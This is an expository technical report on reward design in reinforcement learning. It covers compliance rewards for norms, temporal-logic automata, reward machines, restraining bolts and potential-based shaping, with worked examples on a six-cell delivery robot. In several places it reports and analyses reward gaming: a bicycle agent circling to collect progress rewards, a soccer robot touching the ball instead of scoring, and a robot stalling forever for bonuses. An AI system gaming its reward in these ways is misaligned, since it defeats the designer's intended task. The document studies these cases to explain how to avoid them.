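# When rewarding rule compliance changes which policy is optimal

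## Rules, rewards and the automata that connect them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers often want the agent to follow a rule while it does its job. For instance, a delivery robot should bring parcels to the office, but stop and help if someone on the way is hurt. One way to teach the rule is to give the agent a bonus for complying or a penalty for not complying. This compliance reward is added to the rewards for the job, and the agent maximises the total. The behaviour with the highest total may or may not be the one the designer intended.

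This problem combines the mathematics of sequential decisions, which describes what the agent earns, with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which describes what the rule requires. The two cannot be combined directly, because most learning methods assume that reward depends only on the present situation, while a rule such as "help before the deadline" depends on what happened earlier. Temporal logic can express such rules, and finite automata can track the history they depend on.

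### A robot on six cells

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

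Suppose a floor has two rows of three cells, with T1, T2 and T3 above B1, B2 and B3. The robot starts in B1, and the office is B3. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, or performs the action "help", which leaves it in place. Entering the office earns 10 and ends the run; every other step earns nothing. On some runs, a call for help comes from T2 during the robot's first step only. The start cell therefore counts as two states, one with the call and one without, for a total of seven states.

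A policy is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the straight route from B1 through B2 to B3 earns a reward of 10 on the second step, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A robot that goes up from B2 to T2, helps, and reaches the office through T3 needs five steps, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. When chance plays a part, the expected return is used instead. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. As long as helping earns no reward, the optimal policy here is to drive straight to the office.

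The robot's task is episodic, so each run ends at a terminal state, after which the robot can earn nothing more. Other tasks never end. If each delivery put the robot back in B1 with a new parcel, it would earn 10 on every second step by taking the straight route, and its return would be 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47.4. Such a task needs γ below 1, since otherwise the sum of rewards can grow without limit. A reward of 1 per step gives a return of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) over n steps and 1/(1 − γ) if it continues forever, which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

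The agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities or the reward function. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate of the return for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the current pair part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state. If the next state is terminal, the target is the reward alone. The method converges on an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

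### Kinds of rule

A conditional norm is a rule that applies only in certain circumstances. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) writes it as O(α|β), which means that α is obligatory when β holds. The condition β is the trigger and α is the required act, which in a prohibition is refraining from something. In this report, d is a deadline, r is a bonus and p is the size of a penalty, so the penalty is −p. Φ is a potential, a function that gives every state a number that a designer can use to compute rewards.

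Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three kinds of norm by their timing. A punctual norm requires α at every moment when β holds, such as standing still while the traffic light is red. A maintenance norm requires α continuously from the trigger to the deadline, as when everyone in an operating theatre must keep a mask on from the first cut to the last stitch. An achievement norm requires α at least once before the deadline, as when a guest who borrows an umbrella must return it before checking out. The robot's rule is an achievement norm. Its trigger is the call, the required act is helping, and the deadline is the moment the robot enters the office.

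In *Reward Machines and Norms*, Alechina and Logan (2025) write an obligation with a deadline as a triple of condition, required result and deadline. In their example, from a railway simulation, two trains are heading for each other on the same stretch of track, and one of them should turn off before they meet, onto a track from which it can still reach its destination. The distinction between maintenance and achievement obligations comes from *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* by Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), who also sort deadlines by whether a sanction follows and whether the obligation continues after the deadline. For example, an overdue library book must still be returned, but a cake no longer has to be delivered once the party is over.

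A contrary-to-duty obligation is a norm that applies when another norm has been violated. The encyclopedia entry *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example "If you have hurt her feelings, you should make amends." Ordinary deontic logic handles such norms badly. The classic puzzle is Roderick Chisholm's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* presents in four sentences. Jones ought to go and assist his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The first two sentences seem to imply that he has a duty to tell them, and the last two that he has a duty not to. A reward scheme need not settle which conclusion is right, because the designer can attach a separate reward or penalty to each norm and add them up.

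### From a rule to an automaton

To pay for a rule, the designer needs a test that any course of events either passes or fails. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) supplies one. A trace is a finite list of what was true at each step; for the robot that stops to help, the list runs: call, nothing, help, nothing, office. Three operators do most of the work, with the meanings that Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, a lecture on reward machines, give them:

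- "always φ" holds if φ is true at every step from now to the end of the trace;
- "eventually φ" holds if φ is true now or at some later step of the trace;
- "φ until ψ" holds if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that one.

With these, and with ¬ for "not", the three kinds of norm become:

- punctual: always (β implies α)
- maintenance: always (β implies not (¬d until ¬α))
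- achievement: always (β implies not (¬α until d))

The bracket inside the maintenance formula describes a lapse, in which α fails before any deadline has passed. The one inside the achievement formula describes a deadline that arrives with α still undone. Two details of the achievement formula will matter for rewards. Achieving α on the same step as the deadline is too late, and if a trace ends before any deadline arrives, it satisfies the formula even if α was never achieved.

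These formulas separate compliant traces from the rest, but they do not express obligation, and according to Neufeld and colleagues no LTLf formula can. An obligation describes ideal behaviour and stays meaningful when somebody breaks it, whereas a formula is just false of a trace that violates it.

The next step is to turn the formula "always (β implies α)" into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time. Each state represents what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. If φ stands for "β implies α", then "always φ" means "φ now, and always φ from the next step on". When a step contains β without α, φ fails and no later event can repair the formula, so the remaining requirement is "false", which nothing can satisfy. Otherwise φ holds, and the remaining requirement is the original formula. These are the only two possible requirements, so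 the automaton has two states.

| Present state | β false | β and α both true | β true, α false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton starts in Kept, its accepting state. As long as it is there, the trace so far satisfies the formula. It stays there when the agent performs the required act, and also when the trigger is false and so nothing is required (vacuous compliance). *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) uses the same kind of rewriting to build automata for arbitrary formulas.

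The automaton for the robot's achievement norm has three states: Idle, Owing and Broken. A call moves it from Idle to Owing. Helping returns it to Idle, but reaching the office while it is still in Owing moves it permanently to Broken. Idle and Owing are both accepting states, because the robot violates the norm only if it reaches the office before helping.

### Joining the automaton to the environment

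Now suppose the designer rewards the robot for answering a call. In T2 the robot should help once and then leave. But it is in the same cell before and after helping, so a policy that depends only on the cell must choose each action with the same probability both times. The robot never leaves if it always helps, never helps if it always moves on, and wastes time if it chooses between the two at random.

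The remedy is to make the policy depend on the automaton's state as well. A product state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. The robot helps in (T2, Owing) and heads for the office in (T2, Idle). Seven environment states and three automaton states give at most 21 product states. With product states, the reward depends only on the current step, so the process is an ordinary MDP again and Q-learning applies without change.

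*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) worked out this idea for rewards expressed in temporal logic, using formulas that describe what has happened up to the present step. Its algorithm converts a decision process with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent MDP. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) gave the example of a reward for reaching a goal within k steps of a request. It replaced the explicit list of enlarged states with extra variables that record the relevant history. The resulting MDP can have more states than it needs, but the method doesn't require listing them.

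Brafman and colleagues recast the construction with forward-looking formulas and standard automata. The designer writes a list of formulas, each paired with a reward. Every formula gets its own automaton, and a state of the enlarged process combines the environment's state with the states of all the automata. When the agent acts, the environment changes state with its original probabilities, each automaton makes the single transition its table specifies, and the agent receives the reward for every automaton that lands in an accepting state. Corresponding histories earn the same rewards in both processes, so an optimal policy for the enlarged process is also optimal for the original one, as long as the agent keeps updating the automata as it acts.

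The theorem guarantees that the translation loses nothing, but not that the designer chose good formulas or reward amounts. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as Alechina and Logan warn in their lecture, and the product grows with it. Brafman and colleagues consider the size manageable in most cases, and the norms above need only two or three states each.

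### Reward machines and restraining bolts

An automaton of this kind only accepts or rejects, while a reward machine also gives rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the machine as having a finite set of states, a starting state, possibly some terminal states, a table that gives the next state for each set of events, and a second table that gives the reward. The second table holds numbers in the simple version and reward functions in the general version.

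In the running example, an agent in an office must fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. The reward machine stays in its first state until the agent reaches the coffee, then moves to its second. Reaching the office from the second state gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. A machine without terminal states describes a task that never ends. Because a reward machine has finite memory, it can reward bringing coffee exactly twice but can't base rewards on an unlimited count of visits.

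The designer does not have to draw the machine by hand. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues translate a formula into an automaton and then add the rewards. One of their rules, set in a game world with zombies, requires the agent to stay in the shed at night until daylight. They write it as the punctual formula "always (night implies in shelter)". The English version resembles a maintenance norm with a deadline, but the formula needs no deadline because the trigger, night, lasts exactly as long as the duty.

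Alechina and Logan's lecture describes a strict variant that gives no reward until the task ends, then 1 if the formula holds and minus infinity if it does not. They state that any optimal policy under such a machine satisfies the formula whenever that is possible. But that variant rewards only compliance with the rule. The guarantee no longer holds once a finite bonus competes with other rewards, and the robot on six cells will ignore a call if the bonus for answering it is small enough.

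That competition is normal for a restraining bolt. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. A restraining bolt is a set of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives, in addition to its ordinary rewards, when the formula is satisfied. The bolt may have its own sensors. In one of the paper's examples, a robot serves drinks at a party and perceives only its own position and the locations of people and items, while the bolt can identify the guests and has access to their ages and what each has already received. The bolt passes only the rewards and the current states of its automata to the robot.

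De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from this much information. The proof assumes that the bolt's hidden observations don't help predict what happens next once the agent's own state and the automaton states are known. This assumption about the environment would fail if, for instance, only the bolt could detect that a door was locked.

They also tested the method on tasks including the video game Breakout, where the rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The agent received information about the paddle and the ball, while the bolt received information about the bricks. The agent learned policies that followed the order but were not, in general, optimal. Each training episode ended when the formula was satisfied or could no longer be satisfied, or when the agent reached a maximum number of actions.

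Neufeld and colleagues let the formulas refer to the agent's actions as well as to states, because many norms forbid an act regardless of its result. They also introduced the normative restraining bolt, whose formulas describe violations and carry negative rewards.

### Ways to pay for a rule

The same rule can be rewarded on different schedules. In the scheme of Brafman and colleagues, the agent collects the reward at every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula. If a bonus r is attached to "always (β implies α)", the agent therefore collects r at every step until the first violation. A designer who wants to give the reward only at fulfilment has to choose a formula that is true only at that moment. Brafman and colleagues list a dozen such patterns, including a reward for only the first time a goal follows a command and a reward for each time the goal comes within k steps of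 the command. A penalty works the same way, with a formula that is true at the moment of violation and a reward of −p.

The designer can also wait until the episode ends and judge it as a whole. To do this, Brafman and colleagues add a "stop" action, and De Giacomo and colleagues add a marker that becomes true when the episode ends. They note that this can change which behaviour is optimal, since the agent no longer gets credit for a formula that was true along the way but false at the end. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) instead replaces the true-or-false verdict with a graded one, so that the agent receives informative rewards throughout training.

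On a run with a call, at γ = 0.9, the robot's return without the schedules is 6.561 if it helps first and 9 if it drives straight to the office. The schedules add the following amounts to these returns.

| Payment | Help first, then deliver | Straight to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus r at every compliant step | 4.095r | r |
| Bonus r at fulfilment | 0.81r | 0 |
| Penalty p at violation | 0 | −0.9p |
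| Bonus r at the end, if the rule was kept | 0.656r | 0 |

Helping first becomes better than the straight route once r exceeds about 0.79 under the first schedule, 3.01 under the second and 3.72 under the last, or once the penalty p exceeds 2.71. The bonus at every step has the lowest threshold because the robot collects it five times on the longer route and once on the shorter. These thresholds come from comparing only two routes, so helping first is optimal above them only if no other policy the robot could follow does better.

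## Which policy is meant to stay optimal

Even on a run with a call, the straight route is optimal for the robot's task alone. A designer who adds a compliance reward and hopes to "leave the optimal policy unchanged" could therefore mean that the robot should keep driving past the call, or that it should stop and help. Published guarantees also differ in which policy they preserve, and a reward that meets one guarantee can fail another.

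### Three meanings of "unchanged"

The phrase can mean that the policies that were optimal for the task stay optimal, and the compliance reward only helps the agent find them sooner. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) follows Jonathan Sorg in distinguishing two roles of reward, which can define the task or provide "bread crumbs" that speed up learning. On this reading, the compliance reward has only the second role. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the optimal policies stay optimal in every environment.

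In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which changes to a reward function keep the set of optimal policies the same in a single known environment. The set stays the same if and only if each state s can be given a number Ψ(s) such that the expected new reward plus γΨ(next state) equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal in s before, and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ(s) is then the value of s under the new reward. The designer can therefore lower the reward for suboptimal actions as much as she likes, but all the previously optimal actions must remain tied for best.

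On another reading, the intended policy is the best policy among those that follow the rule. For the robot, that means helping and then taking the shortest way to the office. The task no longer affects whether the robot helps, only which compliant route it takes.

The phrase can also mean that the agent first minimizes the expected number of violations and then, among the policies that tie, picks the one with the highest task return. If some policy never violates the rule, this gives the same answer as looking for the best compliant policy. The two approaches differ when violations are unavoidable. Suppose a faulty motor sometimes carries the robot into the office no matter which policy it follows. Then no policy is certain to comply, so there is no best compliant policy, but the agent can still minimize the expected number of violations.

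Neither of these last two readings allows a trade-off between violations and deliveries. If never delivering a parcel were the only way to rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, both would select the robot that never delivers. A designer who finds that absurd wants a trade-off, and should choose the size of the compliance reward accordingly.

### Preserving the task's optimum or enforcing the rule

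When every optimal policy for the task breaks the rule, no reward for compliance can both preserve the set of optimal policies and make the agent comply. For example, when the robot is in B2 and the call is unanswered, the task-optimal action is to move right into the office. Under Skalse and colleagues' condition, this action must still be best after the reward is added, and turning up towards T2 must still be worse. The robot will therefore drive past the call however the designer spreads the reward over the run.

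The closest case to an exception is an exact tie, which occurs when the penalty for a violation is about 2.71. The straight route and the helpful one then have the same total, so both are optimal. But the tie enlarges the set of optimal policies, and the reward gives the agent no reason to choose the helpful route over the straight one.

A compliance reward that preserves the whole set of optimal policies cannot even break ties in favour of the rule. Suppose the robot starts in T1, nobody calls, and the rule is to keep off B2 because the floor is wet. Three routes reach the office in three steps, and only the one through T2 and T3 avoids B2. Any penalty for entering B2, however small, would remove the other two routes from the optimal set. The guarantee suits a designer whose task reward already makes compliance optimal and who only wants the agent to learn faster.

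### A criterion in task return and compliance pay

Let J(π) be the expected return that a policy π earns from the task alone, and let B(π) be the expected discounted sum of its compliance payments. The agent maximises J + B, so the intended policy π* is optimal exactly when

J(π*) + B(π*) ≥ J(π) + B(π) for every policy π.

Rearranging the terms gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≥ B(π) − B(π*) for every policy π.

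The left side is what the agent would lose on the task by switching from π* to π, and the right side is what it would gain in compliance reward. If π violates the rule because that is better for the task, the left side is negative. The compliance reward for π must then be lower than for π* by at least as much as π gains on the task.

If π* is the best compliant policy, two conditions are enough to satisfy the criterion. First, all compliant policies have the same B, so the agent ranks them by J alone. Second, every violating policy has a lower B, by more than it gains over π* on the task. A compliance reward can break the first condition and still satisfy the criterion, but then the designer also has to check its size against each compliant policy.

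Four policies for the robot show the difference on a run with a call and γ = 0.9. The fast compliant policy helps and then goes to the office. The slow compliant policy helps, drives back through T1 and B1, and then delivers, which takes seven steps instead of five. The violating policy drives straight to the office. The stalling policy moves between B1 and B2 forever. It counts as compliant because it never enters the office, so the deadline never arrives.

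| Policy | J | B, with bonus r at every compliant step | B, with penalty p at violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant and fast | 6.561 | 4.095r | 0 |
| Compliant and slow | 5.314 | 5.217r | 0 |
| Violating | 9 | r | −0.9p |
| Stalling | 0 | 10r | 0 |

The penalty meets both conditions when 0.9p is more than 9 − 6.561 = 2.439. The bonus fails the first condition because the three compliant policies receive different total bonuses. The totals J + B for a few bonus sizes are as follows.

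| Policy | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant and fast | 8.61 | **10.66** | 12.70 | **6.56** |
| Compliant and slow | 7.92 | 10.53 | 13.14 | 5.31 |
| Violating | **9.50** | 10.00 | 10.50 | 6.30 |
| Stalling | 5.00 | 10.00 | **15.00** | 0 |

With the bonus, the fast compliant policy is optimal only if r is between about 0.79 and 1.11. Below that range the violating policy does better, and above it the stalling policy does, because stalling loses 6.561 on the task but gains 5.905r in bonus. If a designer saw the robot ignore calls at r = 0.5 and tripled the bonus to 1.5, the robot would never deliver anything.

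The criterion applies to every policy, not just these four. With up to 21 product states and five actions, the robot has as many as 5²¹ deterministic policies, or nearly 480 trillion. But π* is optimal if no change to its action in a single state would raise the return from that state, so there are at most 84 changes to check. Abel and colleagues use the same fact to test quickly whether a suitable reward exists, by comparing acceptable policies only with those that differ from them in one action.

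### Ethical-optimal policies

Machine ethics researchers have their own terms for the policy a designer intends. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) give the agent three reward functions. R₀ is for the agent's own objective, R_N penalizes norm violations, and R_E rewards praiseworthy acts. Their expected returns are V₀, V_N and V_E. An ethical policy has the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest V₀ among the ethical policies.

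No ethical policy exists if the two maxima cannot be reached together. A robot that could reach an injured person only by crossing a forbidden zone would have to forgo the praise or break the norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore assume that at least one ethical policy exists. They then prove that some weight on the ethical rewards is large enough to make every optimal policy ethical-optimal.

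In their example, the public civility game, an agent finds garbage blocking its way. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 on every other step. Throwing the garbage at another agent costs it 10 in R_N, and pushing the garbage into a bin earns it 10 in R_E. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

| Policy | V₀ | V_N | V_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 |
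| Regimented: spares the other agent but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical: uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 |

The criterion reproduces their result. Here J is V₀, and B is w(V_N + V_E) for a weight w. Compared with the regimented policy, the ethical one gives up 1.68 on the task and gains 2.4w in reward, so w must be at least 0.7. Compared with the unethical policy, it gives up 4.08 and gains 12.4w, so w need only be at least 0.33. The stricter requirement comes from the regimented policy, which breaks no norm. For weights between 0.24 and 0.7 the regimented policy is optimal, which would satisfy a designer who cared only about the prohibition. The designer here wants more than compliance, so the reward for using the bin is meant to make B differ among compliant policies.

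The terms are still used, for example in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) adapted them to systems of norms by dropping the praise and keeping a single penalty. An ethical-optimal policy then has the lowest discounted violation count and, among policies with that count, the highest task return. If some policy never violates the norms, the ethical-optimal policy is also the best compliant policy.

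Two common ways to train such an agent are to add a weighted penalty to the task reward, as in the civility game, and to keep the penalty and reward separate. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent of the second kind, which learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations for every action. It first narrows its choice by estimated violations, then uses estimated reward to choose among the remaining actions. Because this order is strict, the size of the penalty does not matter.

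Neufeld compared the two methods on a small version of the video game Pac-Man with one ghost, which was worth 200 points to eat, and a norm against eating it. Both methods produced the same policy. With it, the agent ate 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 under ordinary Q-learning, and won 82.0% of its games. When Neufeld added a filter that blocked forbidden actions during play, the agent ate 0.001 ghosts per game and won 86.3% of its games. So a policy with far fewer violations was available, but training evidently hadn't reached it. Proving that the intended policy is optimal does not guarantee that an agent will find it in the training time available.

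### Sets of policies that no reward can single out

A designer may accept any of several policies. Abel and colleagues asked when a reward function can make all the acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse. They considered deterministic policies and Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward exists.

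Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the first state contributes to the return under actions 1 and 2, and let y₁ and y₂ be the second state's contributions. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs of returns have the same total, so if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must too.

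Norms about combinations of acts can have this structure. In Chisholm's puzzle, if we set aside his duty to go, Jones may either tell his neighbours he is coming and go, or say nothing and stay. If his state when he decides whether to go doesn't record what he told them, no Markov reward can make only those two courses optimal. Adding an automaton that records the message solves the problem, because going can then earn a reward in the product state where he told them and a penalty in the one where he didn't. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and other researchers similarly resolved the two-state example by constructing a richer state.

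*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general test that also covers policies that mix actions. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that keep to a list of allowed actions for each state. "Always go in the same direction" fails the test because every direction would have to be allowed in every cell, so a robot that kept turning would be acceptable too. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails, since no Markov reward makes that mixture the only optimum.

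For any single deterministic policy, the designer can make it optimal by giving a reward of 0 for its action in each state and −1 for any other. Since a suitable reward exists, when a compliance reward makes some other policy optimal, the cause is the particular reward chosen. But a designer who could specify the right action in every state would not need a learning agent. A compliance reward depends only on whether the agent follows the rule, so the task reward has to determine the rest of the agent's behaviour.

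Abel and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who tests a reward in one building can't assume it will work in the next.

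Using several rewards, each with a minimum, can get around this limitation. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) returns to the two-state example and counts the discounted uses of action 2. At γ = 0.9, the two acceptable policies score about 4.7 and 5.3, and the unacceptable ones score 0 and 10. Requiring a score between 2 and 8 therefore separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. The agent then has to keep its score within these bounds instead of maximising a sum.

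Designers may also want to limit the violations in each run. Suppose one robot commits one violation in every run, and another commits ten in every tenth run and none in the others. Both average one violation per run, so without discounting, a fixed penalty per violation reduces their average return equally. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) point out in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that no weighted sum of task reward and violation penalties can express a per-run limit. They trained agents in the survival game Craftax, where violations included killing harmless animals and cutting down too much wood. One method counted task reward only while the run stayed within its limit, and let the agent observe its running totals.

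This method looked no different from the alternatives on average return and average violations, but it differed in the worst tenth of runs. With a limit of one violation per run, agents with about the same average return committed 1.04 violations in those runs under this method and 2.20 under a weighted sum. Singh and colleagues also gave the running totals to agents trained on a weighted sum. This did not reproduce the result, so the improvement came from the change in the reward, not the extra information.

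## Payments that cancel out: potential-based shaping

A compliance reward cannot change which policy is optimal if every policy earns the same total from it. The right side of the criterion J(π*) − J(π) ≥ B(π) − B(π*) is then zero, so only the task return matters. Potential-based shaping rewards an agent step by step in a way that keeps this total the same for every policy. Its theory explains why some earlier attempts to speed up learning with extra rewards went wrong.

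### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It ended up riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Each lap earned it a reward for 40 to 100 metres of progress towards a distant goal, with no penalty for the ride back. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their explanation that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

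The other classic case is a robot soccer player. The slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describe how its designers rewarded it for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The robot stayed next to the ball and "vibrated", touching it again and again, and never tried to score, because the many small rewards for contact added up to more than the reward for a goal.

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move that stops short of the goal, each of those moves earns 2 while a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns a net reward of 1.

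The remedy in the slides gives each position a potential and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, a forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now earns −4. The table shows an agent's return by the number of detours it makes before riding to the goal, where each detour is one step forward and one step back.

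| Detours | No extra reward | 3 per forward move | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The one-sided reward makes each detour worth taking, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. The potential-based reward raises every return by exactly 9, so riding straight to the goal is still best.

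### The theorem and why it holds

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Let F(s, a, s′) be the extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ under action a. F is potential-based if there is a function Φ of states such that, for every step,

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, adding a potential-based F to any task reward in any environment leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If F is not potential-based, adding it changes which policies are optimal in some environment with some task reward.

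The first half holds under conditions that keep the sums finite. For γ below 1, Φ must be bounded, which it always is when there are finitely many states. For γ = 1, Klassen's slides require that every policy is certain to reach an end state eventually, that the agent receives no further reward there, and that Φ is zero there. If episodes end, Φ must also be zero at the end when γ is below 1. This condition is easy to break in practice.

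To prove the first half, follow a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After n steps, only two terms are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first of these shrinks to zero if the run goes on forever, and it is zero if the run ends because Φ is zero at the end. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on anything the agent does after the start. Every policy's return from a given start state therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies stay in the same order. If the start state is random, every policy's expected return changes by the average of −Φ(s₀), so the order is still the same.

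The robot on six cells makes a good check. Let Φ be minus the number of moves to the office, which gives −2 for B1, −1 for B2, −2 for T2, −1 for T3 and 0 for the office itself. At γ = 0.9, the extra rewards on three of the robot's possible routes are:

| Route | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 1.1, 1 | 2 |
| Help first, then deliver | 1.1, −0.8, 0.2, 1.1, 1 | 2 |
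| Between B1 and B2 forever | 1.1, −0.8, 1.1, −0.8, … | 2 |

Potential-based shaping preserves the differences between policies as well as their order. On a run with a call, the straight route is still ahead of the helpful one by 2.439, so the robot still drives past. Klassen notes that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because a policy that was 0.5 short of the best remains 0.5 short.

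Klassen's slides give a different proof, which works action by action. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q*, and regrouping the terms, shows that Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the same equation under the shaped reward. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the best return after every action in state s, so the best action does not change.

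### Loops can still pay

A common explanation of the theorem is that a potential never rewards going round in a circle. That is true without discounting, and Parr labels it as the intuition for that case. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes the claim for discounted rewards too, writing that "no cycle through a sequence of states yields a net benefit". But going from s to s′ and back earns

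γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[γΦ(s) − Φ(s′)] = (γ² − 1)Φ(s),

which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero or γ is 1. A loop of n steps earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). If Φ is never negative, the loop earns nothing or loses something, and Wiewiora's sentence is correct. If Φ(s) is negative, as it usually is when designers measure distance to a goal, the loop makes a profit. The robot earns 0.38 each time it goes from B1 to B2 and back.

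Standing still is the shortest loop. The robot earns 0.2 for staying in T2 while it helps. The online tutorial *Reward shaping* gives an example, also at γ = 0.9, where the potential is positive (0.6) and an agent loses 0.06 when it walks into a wall and stays where it was.

The shaping reward from this loop does no harm because the robot would receive the same total on any other route. Looping only changes when the reward arrives. After one trip from B1 to B2 and back, the robot has collected 0.38 of its total of 2. The remaining 1.62, discounted to the start of the run, comes from whatever it does next. After ten trips it has collected about 1.76, with 0.24 still to come.

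*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that a constant reward of c at every step is itself potential-based, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. At c = 1 and γ = 0.9, Φ is −10 everywhere. Every loop then yields extra reward, but every policy collects the same discounted total of 10, so the optimal policy stays the same. This holds only in a task that never ends, because an agent that can end the run can also stop the extra reward.

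To test whether a reward is safe, the designer has to check whether all runs from the same start receive the same discounted total, rather than whether some loop yields a net gain.

### One bad environment is enough

The second half of the theorem means that any other kind of extra reward changes the optimal policy in at least one environment, not necessarily in every one. Ng and colleagues add the qualification "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

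The bicycle shows how much depends on the details. Suppose the designer keeps the one-sided reward of 3 but sets γ to 0.99. At the position next to the goal, the agent can take 100 at once, or it can step back and forth forever, earning −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on. The second option has a return of

(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²),

which is about 49. Riding straight to the goal is therefore still optimal, even though the reward is not potential-based. The loop becomes the better choice only when γ is above about 0.995. But if the goal were worth 10 instead of 100, the same reward at the same γ would keep the bicycle from ever arriving.

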